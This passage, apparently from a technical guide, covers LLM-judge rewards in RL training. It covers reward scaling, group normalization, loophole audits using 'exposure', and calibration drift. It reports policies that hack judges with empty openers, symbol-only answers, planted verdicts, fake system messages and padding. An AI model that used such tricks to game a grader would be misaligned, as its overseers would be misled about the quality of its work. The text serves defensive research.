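With log-probability, a single terrible output accounts for nearly all the spread in rewards, so training hardly distinguishes 0.60 from 0.90. With log-odds, an extreme score at either end has a large effect. The high end is more worrying, because an output at 0.9999 may be excellent or may contain something the judge overrates. In this group, training would strongly reinforce that output and ignore the one at 0.90.

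A floor on the probability limits how negative a log-probability reward can get. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trains a policy on the log-probability of a judge's answer, but first clips the probability to between $10^{-6}$ and $1-10^{-6}$, so no reward can fall below −13.8. A reward that low is still far from typical scores, and a builder worried about outliers would need a higher floor, such as 0.01.

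### The cap on a normalized advantage

The −2.47 in the table is almost exactly the lowest value possible with eight outputs. Let $d$ be one output's distance from the group mean. The distances sum to zero, so the other $n-1$ distances sum to $-d$. Their sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal, in which case it is $d^2/(n-1)$. The sample variance therefore satisfies

$$s^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n-1}\left(d^2+\frac{d^2}{n-1}\right)=\frac{n\,d^2}{(n-1)^2}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{|d|}{s}\;\le\;\frac{n-1}{\sqrt n}$$

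The cap on an output's scaled score is 1.5 in a group of four outputs, 2.47 in a group of eight and 7.9 in a group of 64. An output reaches the cap when all the others have the same score, however far its own score is above theirs. In a group of eight, a log-odds score of 2,000 gets no more weight than one of 20 if the other seven scores are zero.

The cap limits the advantage of one output in one group, but training can reward the same loophole repeatedly. If one output in a group of eight uses a loophole and the other seven tie at a lower score, its advantage is 2.47. If four use it, each gets 0.94, and if seven use it, each gets 0.35. This advantage is largest when the loophole is rare and stays positive until every output uses it.

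Several common setups have no such cap. If the code subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, a probability reward can't give an advantage above $(n-1)/n$, but a log-odds reward has no limit on the advantage. With log-odds, the output at 0.9999 would get an advantage of 7.0 and the one at 0.90 about 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch leaves a much looser cap, about 21 for 64 groups of eight. Best-of-$n$ selection keeps only the highest-scoring output, so an output with an extremely high score excludes all the others, whichever of the three scales the code uses.

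### A comparison of probability and log-probability

The most systematic comparison of these scales comes from Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. Like RLPR, they reward the policy's own probability of a reference answer, so no judge is involved. Their code subtracts the mean reward of the other outputs and doesn't divide by a standard deviation. The binary baseline samples an answer and checks it against the reference. These are the percentages of math problems solved by two 3-billion-parameter models, first when the trained policy always picks its most probable token and then when it samples:

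| Model and test | Greedy: binary | Greedy: probability | Greedy: log-probability | Sampled: binary | Sampled: probability | Sampled: log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 36.8 | 25.8 |

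Using log-probability instead of probability as the reward makes little difference when answers are decoded greedily, but gives much worse results when they are sampled. This is because log-probability heavily penalizes a policy for giving the reference answer a tiny probability, which trains it to spread its probability over several answers. A frozen judge's log-probability wouldn't have this effect, since it doesn't measure the policy's own uncertainty.

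The probability reward failed on long reference answers, such as proofs, because the probability of a whole proof is a product of hundreds of token probabilities and is practically zero whatever the reasoning. Training on probability left Llama's average log-probability per answer token almost unchanged, from −1.287 to −1.286, while training on log-probability raised it to −1.112. But training on log-probability also cut the policy's reasoning from 474 tokens to nine, and it only matched ordinary fine-tuning on the proofs.

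This only partly applies to a judge. A yes-probability comes from one token, so it doesn't shrink as the answer gets longer, but a strict judge can still give every output to a hard prompt a probability near zero. With a probability reward, such a group provides almost no training signal unless the advantages are divided by the standard deviation. With that division, scores of 0.0001 and 0.0002 get full-sized advantages, which amplifies noise as in the narrow group. Similarly, Yu and colleagues note that averaging token probabilities over the length of a reference answer is redundant in GRPO, where a constant factor cancels, but could be crucial in methods without group normalization.

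### Bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways to transform the score of a trained reward model. Their own method subtracts the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference response to the same prompt and applies the logistic function, giving $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one epoch. DeepSeek-V3 then compared its responses with those of the starting model, and the researchers adjusted the win rates for length:

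| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unshaped score | 0.1% |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log of the logistic function, centered on a high percentile | 47.6% |
| Logistic function, centered on a reference response | 70.8% |

The unshaped reward led to severe reward hacking, with the score rising while the win rate collapsed. Clipping also failed, perhaps because its limits rise with the running mean. The last two rows come closest to comparing log-probability with probability. The reward corresponding to log-probability, which has no lower limit, did worse, but the two rewards also use different centers.

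A two-way yes-probability is already the logistic function of the log-odds, so it has fixed bounds, but it isn't centered. If most outputs start with log-odds around 5, the function is nearly flat from the first step. Subtracting a reference output's log-odds of 5 would change the narrow group's probabilities to about 0.40, 0.46, 0.53 and 0.63, and would require one extra judge call per prompt. Fu and colleagues didn't try this with a prompted judge. Their shaping also had a smaller effect with GRPO than with PPO, which they attribute to GRPO having no value model for large rewards to destabilize. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small when the whole group is on the flat part of the curve, so the division spreads the scores out again.

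The theoretical case for bounds is that, without them, the penalty on drift from the reference policy can fail. This penalty is usually a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They prove that the penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no drift, yet are no more useful than the reference policy.

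For example, suppose a policy produces an output with a reward of 10,000 once in every thousand attempts, which adds about 10 to its mean reward. If the reference policy exceeds a reward of $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, it produces such outputs once in 100 million attempts, and raising their frequency to one in a thousand adds about 0.01 nats of KL divergence. If the probability is $e^{-t}$, the same change adds about 10 nats. Very rare hacking therefore requires little KL divergence only when the reward's tail is heavy. For light-tailed errors that are independent of utility, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's utility grow without limit, provided utility has no upper limit.

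They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. The probability is bounded, and the log-probability has no upper tail because it can't exceed zero, so only the log-odds scale could have the problem. The two reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed, but they didn't test a judge's log-odds. The bound has to apply to each output's score, because applying a logistic function to the mean reward doesn't solve the problem.

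Bounding the reward doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, the optimal policy's divergence is at most $1/\beta$, since beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. With $\beta=0.01$ the limit is 100 nats, which is very loose. A bad output scored at 0.99 also still gets a higher reward than a good one scored at 0.90. The two-way probability is still the safer choice for a first run, because it needs no clipping and limits the influence of any one extreme score. Log-odds make sense when good outputs all score close to 1 and labeled examples show that the differences among them are real.

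### What to do about narrow groups

Researchers training image generators have studied narrow groups most closely, because their reward models often give very similar scores to images made from the same prompt. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) show that the gradient contains a factor of one over the group's standard deviation, so tiny score differences can drive large updates. They call this an "illusory advantage". In their runs with HPSv2, a reward model trained on human preferences, the reward kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from around step 160. With UnifiedReward, another reward model, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2 had the narrower groups and failed earlier, which fits the explanation, though two reward models can differ in many other ways.

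The proposed remedies treat the two groups of four very differently. The table shows the advantage of the best output in each:

| Method | Narrow group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Win rates computed from the scores | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Group mean subtracted, no division | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Division by the standard deviation of both groups together | 0.018 | 1.77 |
| 0.05 added to the group's standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.97 |
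| Groups with a high mean and low spread dropped | none | 1.16 |

*Pref-GRPO* uses win rates as the remedy. A separate model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This raised the score on the researchers' own benchmark from 63.6 with UnifiedReward to 69.5. To see whether the gain came from the new model or from win rates, they also computed win rates from UnifiedReward's scores, which gave 64.3 and reduced the drift toward dark images.

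Wang and colleagues explain the benefit of win rates partly by their larger variance within a group, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels that effect. Four distinct scores, however close together, always produce win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so they give the same advantages as four evenly spaced scores. Win rates computed from scores can remove outliers and uneven spacing, but they give noise in the ranking as much weight as before. Most of the improvement on the benchmark came from the pairwise model, which may simply judge similar images better.

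Removing the division shrinks the narrow group's advantages. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GARDO* on an image model rewarded for the accuracy of the text in its images. Standard GRPO without a KL penalty raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93 but lowered HPSv3, a preference score not used in training, from 9.70 to 8.11. Without the division, accuracy was 0.92 and HPSv3 was 8.32, so the change recovered about an eighth of the loss. Also adding a small KL penalty brought HPSv3 to 9.89, with an accuracy of 0.86. With log-odds as the reward, removing the division would shrink narrow groups' advantages less, because the best outputs in the two example groups would still get advantages of 0.51 and 1.39.

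*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that raises each output's distance from the group mean to a power above 1, keeps its sign, and normalizes over the batch. With a power of 2, a distance 100 times smaller gets 10,000 times less weight. On the GenEval benchmark, the larger of the paper's two image models scored 0.67 with this method and 0.54 with a GRPO baseline. The method assumes that large differences are more trustworthy than small ones, so it would reinforce outputs that exploit a loophole in the judge and score far above the rest.

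Of these remedies, only filtering has evidence from a prompted judge's token probabilities. In Edit-R1, the training method described in *Uniworld-V2* (2025), a frozen vision-language model rates an edited image from 0 to 5. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the model's token probabilities and rescaled from 0 to 1. Training discards a group if its rewards have a mean above 0.9 and a variance below 0.05. The policy scored 7.54 on an editing benchmark before training, 7.74 after training with a 32-billion-parameter judge, and 7.76 with the filter added.

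A gain of 0.02 is too small to show much. Edit-R1 uses a different algorithm from GRPO, and the paper suggests dividing by the standard deviation of all rewards, in which case narrow groups would already have little weight. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.9 can't have a variance above 0.09, so a variance limit of 0.05 removes most high-scoring groups, while a standard deviation limit of 0.05 would remove only the narrow ones. The filter removes only groups with a high mean, so it keeps groups where every score is close to zero.

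*Uniworld-V2* compared several scores with human preferences between edited images. A 0–5 rating, averaged using its token probabilities, matched the human preference on 74.7% of pairs, the two-way yes-probability on 67.0%, and a sampled rating on 60.8%. For outputs of similar quality, an averaged rating may therefore work better than a yes-or-no question.

### Graded or binary rewards

Suppose all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong. Seven have a yes-probability of 0.010, and the eighth, which ends with a claim that the author checked the result twice, has 0.014. The most probable verdict is "No" for all eight, so a binary reward gives every solution an advantage of zero. The graded reward gives the eighth solution an advantage of 2.47, the highest possible. Training then makes such claims more common, and further embellishments can raise the score again. A graded reward can thus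 train the policy to exploit a loophole long before any verdict changes, especially on prompts the policy can't solve.

This improvement would be slower with sampled verdicts. At these probabilities, only about 8% of groups would contain at least one "Yes", and it would usually go to one of the other seven solutions. The eighth solution still has the highest expected raw reward, but the policy would need many more samples to learn to prefer it.

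The same numbers can also support an argument for graded rewards. If the eighth solution scored 0.014 because it contained one more correct step, the graded reward would encourage progress that a binary reward misses. The advantage formula gives the same result whether a higher score comes from better work or better presentation, so the outcome depends on which of these usually causes small increases in the judge's score. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* gives some evidence that graded scores can reward partial progress. Its judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is asked whether it wrote a response, and the reward is the log-probability of a positive answer. Even among incorrect responses, better ones tended to score higher. On two of four tasks, this reward trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy better than a 0-or-1 check of correctness did.

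Removing sampling noise may help less than it seems. In the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the probability reward and the binary reward have the same expected value, so they differ mainly in noise. Models trained with the probability reward scored 0.4 to 3.2 points higher with greedy decoding, but no higher or up to 2.0 points lower with sampling. Those runs used 32 outputs per prompt, which averages out much of the noise, so the benefit could be larger with four or eight outputs.

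*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* compared several functions of the same judge's probability as rewards, and log-probability improved the policy most. The researchers also trained policies on repeated one-token answers from GPT-5 Mini, whose token probabilities were unavailable. Accuracy rose on three of the four tasks, compared with all four when DeepSeek V4 Flash supplied probabilities. The judge and the type of score both changed, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two types. Both experiments asked the judge about authorship, so they provide little evidence about judging correctness.

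Other experiments compare coarser and finer scores without using token probabilities. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria, giving each criterion either a "True" or "False" verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. They trained policies with GRPO on each type of score and had a stronger model grade the results. Policies trained on ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Ratings also produced fewer ties in every setting. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts, so the finer scale probably made up for some lost accuracy. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that rewarding the share of an answer's claims that were supported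 had only a marginal advantage over a 0-or-1 reward.

None of these runs isolates the effect of a graded yes-probability on reward hacking. Policies have exploited graded judges, both in the collapses that Shen and colleagues observed and in Edit-R1, where a policy trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge produced edits that strayed from the original image. But neither study trained a matching policy on the same judge's binary verdicts. A proper test would keep the judge, its instruction and the prompts fixed, and train several policies on each of three rewards: the probability, the most probable verdict and a sampled verdict. It would also have to match the size of the updates, because changing the reward changes their size through group normalization. It would then compare gold labels for the policies' outputs at equal proxy reward.

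## Auditing the judge for loopholes before training

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which the policy stopped answering questions but still earned high rewards. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw each question, the policy's output and a reference answer, then generated "YES" for a reward of 1 or "NO" for a reward of 0. During the run, outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy responded to 94% with only the words "Thought Process:". Nearly all the other outputs were similar openers without a solution. The judge accepted about 90% of these outputs as correct.

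### How often judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten answers that contained no solution, such as a single punctuation mark or an opener in one of several languages. They paired each answer with questions from five collections and counted how often each judge accepted it. For most of the judges, they also measured agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

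| Judge | Agreement with people | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 verdicts | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated solutions added | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

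The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge agreed with people more often than the 7-billion-parameter one did, but it accepted five times as many empty answers. Measuring agreement on ordinary answers can't reveal this weakness because ordinary answers are rarely empty.

The last row shows the researchers' retrained judge. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each solution, labeled it "NO", and added these examples to an existing set of verdicts. None of the ten test answers appeared in the new data. Retraining barely changed the judge's agreement with people. Most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B came with the 160,000 ordinary verdicts, although the fine-tuned judges also used a different prompt, with an instruction to reject incomplete solutions. The researchers did not train a policy against the retrained judge, so these results show only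 that it rejects empty answers in a fixed test.

Changing the prompt can also reduce false positives. When the researchers removed the question and left only the output and the reference answer, the 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. They suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare their own answer with the reference. On open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge without a reference answer still needs to see the question. Asking for reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the larger judge's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

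A false-positive rate therefore depends on both the judge and its instruction. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the same 72-billion-parameter judge with an instruction that left out the question and told it to reject nonsense. It accepted 0.4% of answers made only of symbols.

### Kinds of loophole and how to look for them

Huang and colleagues tested 13 kinds of bad answer. Some have no content, such as lone symbols or random characters. Others say the answer is correct without giving one, sometimes adding a claim of expertise or the beginning of a proof. Others address the judge directly, for example by imitating a system message or planting a verdict in the answer. Some wrap a short verdict in formatting code or unusual characters. Zhao and colleagues found a fourteenth kind, openers.

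These patterns replace the solution, but a loophole can also be something added to a real attempt, such as padding or a claim to have checked the work. A builder also needs to test the judge on failures specific to the task, such as the empty programs that Shen and colleagues observed.

Fuzzing is a systematic way to find such cases. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to programs that check answers. The code alters outputs so that the correct label is certain, for instance by putting the right number in the working but a wrong one at the end. It then runs each output through a loose checker and a strict one, and collects those that only the loose checker accepts. The loose math checker accepted 83% of incorrect outputs. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a tighter comparison of numbers removed the remaining errors.

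A stricter checker may also parse fewer outputs. In a test of two existing math checkers, the one that accepted no incorrect answers parsed 76 of 100 outputs, while the other parsed 90. The stricter checker still accepted all 40 correct answers, but it might reject other correct answers in unusual formats. Ray recommends reporting a checker's acceptance and parse rates alongside its false-positive rate.

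Ray's checkers were rule-based and gave rewards of 0 or 1, and the experiments did not train a language model. To adapt the method to a judge, a builder can cut the policy's own solutions off after the first sentence, change their final answers, or replace them with solutions to other questions. The builder can then score these altered outputs again with a stronger judge, or with the same judge under a stricter instruction, to decide which ones to read first.

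### Exposure

A list of loopholes doesn't show which ones a policy will exploit in training. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using a judge's generated verdicts on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the judge, the reward stayed close to the gold labels from GPT-4o. But in a separate test, the same judge accepted 24% of symbol-only answers and 21% of gibberish, so it had loopholes that the policy did not exploit.

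A loophole can spread only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure. If a training step uses $N$ outputs, the policy produces a pattern at rate $p$, and the judge accepts it with false-positive rate $F$, then

$$\text{exposure}=N\,p\,F$$

This is the expected number of rewarded outputs per step that show the pattern.

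To test whether exposure predicts exploitation, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on math problems with integer answers. A judge compared each answer with the reference and generated a verdict, which was the only reward. A rule-based checker supplied the gold labels. The researchers tested seven judges, with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, and all 14 kinds of pattern. They measured each pattern's false-positive rate on 471 problems, using one fixed example for every pattern except gibberish, for which they drew fresh random text each time. Even the recent judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had one large loophole. It accepted a symbol-only answer on 85% of problems but almost never accepted the other patterns.

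On its own, the policy produced one of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 outputs, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. The researchers therefore made the patterns more frequent by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with patterns. They prepared three versions of this data. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third, so its share did not depend on how readily a judge accepted it.

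The researchers did 36 main training runs of 300 steps each. In 24 of them, they used each of four judges on hard problems and on easy problems, with each of the three versions of the data. Another nine runs used three other judges on hard problems only, again with each version of the data, and three control runs used no patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of outputs that were wrong, showed the pattern and got the judge's approval rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

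Policies exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how often each measure identified the first pattern exploited. It also gives the area under the ROC curve for separating exploited from unexploited patterns in the 24 runs with the first four judges.

| Measure before training | First pattern identified | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
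| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| Rate in the policy's outputs | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |

The false-positive rate already separated exploited patterns from the rest well, but it often did not predict which pattern the policy would exploit first. In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern exploited neither had the highest false-positive rate nor appeared most often in the policy's outputs.

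The researchers also made six runs with two patterns each, which together accounted for 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure was higher for one pattern, while either the false-positive rate or the policy's rate was higher for the other. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

### Working through an audit

Lyu and colleagues estimated the policy's rates from 4,000 outputs for each starting policy and difficulty level. With their 256 outputs per training step, the calculation for three hypothetical patterns would be:

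| Pattern | Policy's rate | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opener with no solution | 4% | 61% | 6.2 |
| Unsupported claim of correctness | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |
| Random characters | 4% | 5% | 0.5 |

The claim of correctness fools the judge most easily, but the opener would earn about nine times as many rewards at the start. The opener's exposure is 6.2, well above 1.92, the lowest at which any pattern took off in the main runs. On hard problems, the policy exploited a loophole in 12 of the 13 runs where the highest exposure was at least 1.92, and in none of the eight runs below that level.

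The 1.92 figure shouldn't be treated as a safety limit. Exploitation started later when exposure was lower, after a number of steps roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The researchers' fitted formula predicts that the opener would take off around step 43 and the claim of correctness around step 410, after their runs had ended. The second prediction goes beyond the data, but it suggests that a weaker loophole could become dangerous in a longer run. In three of the two-pattern runs, a pattern with an initial exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 took off after the policy had exploited the other one.

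The sample also has to be large enough to find rare patterns. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 outputs, its rate is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, which gives an exposure of at most 0.19. With only 400 outputs, the bound would be about 1.9, so the audit could miss a pattern near the level where exploitation began.

### Why policies exploited loopholes only on hard prompts

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on problems that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it had solved five to seven times, no pattern became common, even with an exposure of 9.4.

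The difference follows from the advantage formula. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight outputs in a group. The mean reward is $q$ and the sample variance is $8q(1-q)/7$, so an accepted output receives an advantage of

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the three judges vulnerable to these patterns accepted 19% to 23% of outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted output therefore had an advantage of about 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems, since they accepted 14.7% of the patterned outputs on both, but each patterned output they accepted on a hard problem counted about 2.6 times as much.

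Rejected outputs matter too, because they receive a negative advantage. Averaging over acceptances and rejections, an output with the pattern has an expected advantage of

$$\frac{F-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}$$

For the opener with $F=0.61$, the expected advantage is 0.96 when $q=0.20$ and −0.06 when $q=0.64$. Training would reinforce the opener on hard problems and slightly discourage it on easy ones, where an ordinary answer is more likely to earn a reward. Multiplying a version of this advantage by the policy's rate gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure.

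The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result, but the gap in advantages remained among problems from a single source. An audit should therefore measure the judge's overall acceptance rate on the prompts the run will use, especially the hardest ones. If the policy can't solve a prompt, one accepted loophole may be the only rewarded output in its group and so receive the maximum advantage of 2.47.

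### Why the more accurate judge did worse

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had withstood their first run. Its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But a policy trained against the fine-tuned judge began to output single symbols and gibberish after about 450 iterations. The reward rose while the gold labels became worse.

Lyu and colleagues compared these two judges with the same starting policies. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted a symbol-only answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge, and an opener on 61%, compared with 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

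An accuracy test doesn't count these mistakes unless its outputs contain the patterns. The policy naturally produces these patterns in 19 of 174,760 outputs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a one-in-ten chance of containing any. Fine-tuning can therefore improve the judge on the test outputs while making it worse on outputs that become common during training.

Higher accuracy doesn't always bring this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical and scientific questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, which agreed with a panel of reference judges 92% of the time. The reward stayed close to the panel's scores throughout, and the share of newly credited rubric items that the panel considered wrong did not trend upward. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against xVerify-3B, a judge that had been resistant to their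 patterns and gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The reward always differed from the gold labels by less than 0.004. That judge was also trained differently, so the result doesn't show that reading a verdict immediately is enough to prevent exploitation.

### A version for graded scores

The evidence on exposure comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained for 300 steps on math problems with integer answers. Fine-tuning had made the patterns far more common than they would naturally be, and the 12 runs that showed exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies. All the judges generated verdicts, so the reward was always 0 or 1. When the reward is the probability of "Yes", a pattern can increase it even if the judge never prefers "Yes".

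For one prompt, let $\mu$ be the mean score of the policy's outputs, $\sigma$ their standard deviation, and $m$ the mean score of bad outputs that show the pattern. With group normalization, such an output has an expected advantage of about $(m-\mu)/\sigma$. If the policy produces the pattern at rate $p$, the total advantage it collects in a step of $N$ outputs is about

$$N\,p\,\frac{m-\mu}{\sigma}$$

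For 0-or-1 rewards, $m$ is the false-positive rate, $\mu$ is the acceptance rate $q$, and $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The formula is then the same, apart from the factor $N$, as the measure that reached 0.993 in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. The graded version follows from the same reasoning but is untested.

Suppose outputs to hard prompts have a mean yes-probability of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the 4% of outputs that contain a certain pattern always score 0.45. Their advantages add up to $256\times0.04\times0.15/0.20\approx7.7$ per step. A binary audit with a cutoff of 0.5 would miss the pattern, because a score of 0.45 never counts as a false positive. The level of 1.92 doesn't apply to this total, because that level is for a count of rewarded outputs, not a sum of advantages.

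The formula assumes that the pattern is too rare to change the group's mean and spread. This assumption fails when the scores in a group are close together. If all the ordinary outputs have the same score, $\sigma$ is zero and the formula gives infinity, although group normalization caps the actual advantage. It is safer to replace one output in each real group with a patterned one, compute its advantage exactly as the training code would, and average over prompts before multiplying by $Np$. If the pattern adds text to a real attempt, the same attempt should be compared with and without that text.

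*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence on graded rewards, though most of its scoring programs did not use a judge. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request. The researchers could compute which features of the request mattered, so they had an exact gold score for each explanation. Before training, they measured how often a scoring program preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average.

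One proxy rewarded explanations for citing enough features to justify the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. It preferred the worse explanation in 21% of pairs and was too generous on average. Training against it raised the proxy reward to 0.940 but lowered the gold score from 0.731 to 0.667, as the policy padded its explanations with extra features. Training on the exact score raised the gold score to 0.871. A different generous proxy preferred the worse explanation in only 13% of pairs but also led to padding. Proxies with random errors did not cause padding, even one that made the wrong choice in 14% of pairs, so the direction of the errors matters as well as their frequency.

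A language-model judge did no harm in this setting. The generous padding proxy lowered the gold score relative to exact-reward training in all ten replication runs, though by varying amounts. These experiments support checking whether a graded score favors a particular kind of bad output, but they don't test the formula above.

### Closing the loopholes

Ordinary text can flip a yes-or-no judge's verdict. Retraining the judge on such text is the fix with the most direct support from training runs. In the GRPO runs in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), it prevented every collapse seen with the original judge.

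For a graded reward, the retrained judge's probabilities need checking as well as its verdicts. Zhao and colleagues trained their judge to give "NO" a high probability for empty answers, but their tests counted only verdicts. A judge could reject all empty answers and still give them a yes-probability of 0.30, while giving an honest but wrong solution 0.05. Group normalization would then favor the empty answers. Retraining can also change the judge's calibration and its sensitivity to wording, so the builder has to repeat those tests.

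When there are too many loopholes to fix at once, the number of false positives each fix removes is a poor guide to priority. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied a tiny model that learned single-digit multiplication from 0-or-1 rewards. They compared two fixes to the checker that removed equally many false positives. True accuracy was 98.7% after removing a wrong answer that the checker accepted for every problem, and 90.9% after removing wrong answers that it accepted for only one problem each. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

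This happens because the same parameters produce the answers to all problems. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem can make it more likely on others, while rejecting it elsewhere makes it less likely again. If the checker accepts an error on every problem, no rejections counteract the rewards. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models, but the result supports first fixing errors that recur across prompts.

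Lyu and colleagues tested a less demanding fix, a rule that rejects one pattern before it can earn a reward. In two repeated runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern first as it had in the original run. In two others, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited first, and the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run.

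## How training shifts the probabilities, and how to watch it

Before training, a builder can test the judge only on outputs from the starting policy. Training then changes the mix of outputs, which can ruin the judge's calibration even though its parameters stay the same.

### How a frozen judge loses calibration

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 outputs and gives each a yes-probability of 0.9 or 0.3. Some of the 0.9 outputs are exploits, meaning bad outputs that use a loophole.

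| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outputs scored 0.9 | 390 (360 good) | 400 (369 good) |
| Exploits scored 0.9 | 10 (none good) | 500 (none good) |
| Outputs scored 0.3 | 600 (180 good) | 100 (30 good) |
| Share good among outputs scored 0.9 | 90% | 41% |
| Mean score | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Share good overall | 54% | 40% |

The judge still gives any particular output the same score as before. Its 0.9 is also still about right for ordinary outputs, since 92% of them are good both times. But exploits have grown from 2.5% to 56% of the outputs scored 0.9. If $e$ is that share and $g$ is the share of ordinary outputs that are good, then

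$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{score }0.9)=(1-e)\,g$$

Here $g$ stays at 0.92 while $e$ rises, so the result falls from 0.90 to 0.41. The expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.44. The area under the ROC curve falls from 0.79 to 0.52, so the scores rank outputs barely better than chance.

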